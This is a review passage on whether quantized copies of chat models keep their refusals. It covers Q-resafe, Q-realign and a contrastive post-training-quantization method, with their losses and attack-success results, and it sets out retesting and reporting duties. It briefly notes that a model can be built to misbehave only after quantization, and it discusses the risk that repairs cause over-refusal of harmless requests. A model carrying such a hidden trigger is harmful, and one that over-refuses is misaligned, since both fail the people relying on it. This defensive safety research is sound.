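Passing one of these checks doesn't show that a service is safe. Gao and colleagues used prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia text, which reveal little about refusals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied their test to unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, and included harmful requests among the prompts. It warns that a pass covers only the samples in the test. The checks also measure how much a service's outputs differ from the original model's, so a service that fails may still refuse as reliably as the original. To find out whether it does, the tester has to run the safety test through the service.

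Research cited by Chen and colleagues has shown that a model can also be built to misbehave only after quantization, so testers need to check the final file.

### Repairing a copy with Q-resafe

If a copy fails and its parent passes in the same software, the simplest remedy is to use more bits or another quantization method. Repair makes sense when the copy has to stay small.

Q-resafe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the copy to prefer its parent's answers:

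1. Give the same prompts to the parent and the copy. Mark the parent's answer *w* as preferred and the copy's answer *l* as dispreferred.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the answer. Select the highest-scoring weights, by default the top 60%.
3. Train the selected weights to make *w* more likely and *l* less likely.
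4. Round the changes to the copy's low-precision format and add them to its weights.
5. Recalculate the scores every 1,000 training steps, because the most important weights change during training.

Step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method. If π is the probability that the copy now gives an answer and π₀ is the probability before the repair, the loss is

−ln σ(β[ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

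The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of *w* and halves that of *l*, the loss falls to 0.22.

No step checks that the parent's answer is better. The parent usually refuses harmful requests, so the copy learns to refuse them. On harmless requests, the copy mainly learns to write like its parent.

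These are attack success rates for 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The AWQ row uses the changed sampling setting described above.

| Quantization method | Before repair | After repair | Original model, same sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| AWQ | 42.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% |

The first two repairs recovered nearly all the lost safety. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't select weights, did equally well (1.5% and 2.4%) but took 3.8 to 9.6 GPU-hours instead of 1.2, so selection saves time without improving safety. In a separate experiment, the attack success rate was 1.8% after updating 60% of the weights and 13.9% after updating only 20%. These results don't fit Chen and colleagues' description of the selected weights as a small, essential portion of the model.

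For the AWQ repair, Chen and colleagues avoided training by keeping the most important weights at 16 bits and quantizing the rest to 4. If they kept their default share of 60% at 16 bits, the repaired "4-bit" copy would average 11.2 bits per weight, and much of its improvement would come from being less compressed.

Repair was less complete when the model had been quantized with harmful examples. The repaired Llama copy still had an attack success rate of about 14%, far below the unrepaired copies' rates but far above the original's.

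### Building safety into the quantization step

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a special task, which can weaken its refusals before anyone quantizes it. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) restore some of those refusals during quantization. For each layer of the model as it was before fine-tuning, they train a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations. Then they choose quantization settings that keep the layer's output on harmless requests close to what it was and push the activations for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

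Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions, of which 10% were malicious examples, and then applied the method at 8 bits:

| Model | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | After Q-realign | Knowledge score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3 | 72.8 |

With 4-bit weights, the repaired Llama's rate was 13.6%. When the activations were also 4-bit, the rate fell to 2.9%, but Tan and colleagues rightly treat that result as meaningless because the knowledge score dropped to 28.4 and the text became less coherent.

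Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use no harmful requests at all. They compare the copy with two references, the chat model and the base model from which its developer trained it:

loss = KL(chat‖copy) − α × KL(base‖copy)

The first term pulls the copy toward the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes the copy away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The idea is that safety training accounts for part of that difference, so a copy that drifts back toward the base model may lose its safety behavior.

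With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% with this method on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, compared with 57.5% with the best existing method. The original model scored 62.6%. The gain for Qwen2-7B was only 0.3 points. The Llama gain may be partly luck, because the team tried several values of α on the same benchmark and 60.1% was the best result. The other values gave 58.1% to 59.0%. A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests, although Qwen2-7B did give fewer harmful answers on AdvBench with this method than with the others.

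### Whether the repairs hold up

A repair may work only on requests like those used to make it. Q-realign does well on this point because Tan and colleagues took their harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and tested on AdvBench. Wee and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text, so their test questions were also new to the method. Q-resafe's best results came from ordinary instructions and a test on AdvBench, but its harmful examples also came from AdvBench, so those results are weaker evidence. AdvBench's requests are blunt and in English, so success on them doesn't show that a repaired copy resists jailbreaks or refuses harmful requests in Korean.

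None of the three papers' main results include a test of over-refusal, so they can't show whether a repaired copy recognizes harmful requests better or just refuses more readily. They do show that the repaired models keep their general abilities, but a model can answer ordinary questions well and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Q-realign seems most at risk of causing over-refusal because it pushes harmful requests away from harmless ones, and a harmless request that sounds dangerous may move with the harmful ones.

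A repaired copy is a new file, so it needs the full test again, including harmless borderline requests and prompts not used in the repair. It should be compared with a model whose behavior the developer wants. For Q-realign, that is the model before fine-tuning, because a copy that matched the fine-tuned model would still be unsafe.

### Reporting duties and the cost of retesting

In his opinion article, Ferrara points out that regulation such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly depends on documented evaluations. He argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that rules should require developers to name the configuration they deploy.

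The stereotyped answers that the article reports are weak evidence that compression does harm, since Ferrara later found them about as often at full precision. There is still a case for naming the configuration, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a published result applies to the model they have.

A useful report would give the file's hash, its measured bits per weight and the calibration data. It would also state the chat template, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning mode, length limit, and the serving software and its version. These details take little effort to record, and they belong beside the margin, churn and item-level results in Singh's reporting standard.

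A duty to retest is harder to define. The original developer can test the versions it releases or serves, but not every file that others make later. Repackagers are better placed to test those files. A few repackagers account for a large share of downloads, so their tests alone would cover many users.

Testing a copy takes a modest amount of computing. Based on Ferrara's records, generating answers takes an estimated 4 GPU-hours per file for the short checks of refusal and bias, and 24 for the open-ended tests, which revealed the largest changes. Judging the answers and paying people to check the judges cost extra, but a developer can reuse the judges and prompts for many copies.

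The risk depends on how many people use a copy and what it could help them do. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a year, and its operator estimates a 5% chance that a new copy's refusal rate has dropped by 10 percentage points. A drop that size would mean 10,000 more harmful requests answered each year. The expected increase is therefore 500 a year, which easily justifies spending a few dozen GPU-hours on testing. For a copy that receives 20 such requests a year, the expected increase is 0.1, and a short test would usually be enough. The exception is a model that could help with something catastrophic, such as a biological weapon, because even one lost refusal could do enough harm to justify testing every copy.
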